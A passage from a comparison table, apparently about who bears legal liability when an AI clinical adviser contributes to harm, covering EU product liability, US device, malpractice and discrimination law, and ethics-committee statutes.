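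| EU product liability | Compensation for death or injury from a defect, without proof of fault | None under the directive | None, unless it counts as a manufacturer | Close to fair after a death; weak when the harm is an overridden refusal |
| US device law | Device requirements, unless the adviser is exempt | No direct duty | No direct duty as a user | The exemption relies on a clinician's review, which may be poor |
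| US battery, malpractice and product law | Uncertain, because software may not be a product | Respect valid refusals and meet the standard of care | Answer for employees and, in many states, for its own policies | The clinician is the easiest person to sue, even for a fault he could not see |
| US discrimination rules and state AI laws | Mostly limits on how it presents the product | Review and disclosure in some states | Identify and reduce discrimination | The hospital must look for bias in software whose design it may be unable to inspect |
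| Ethics-committee statutes | No duty and probably no immunity | Immunity in Texas if he follows the procedure | Maintain a committee in some states | A family may be unable to hold anyone liable for bad advice from a committee |
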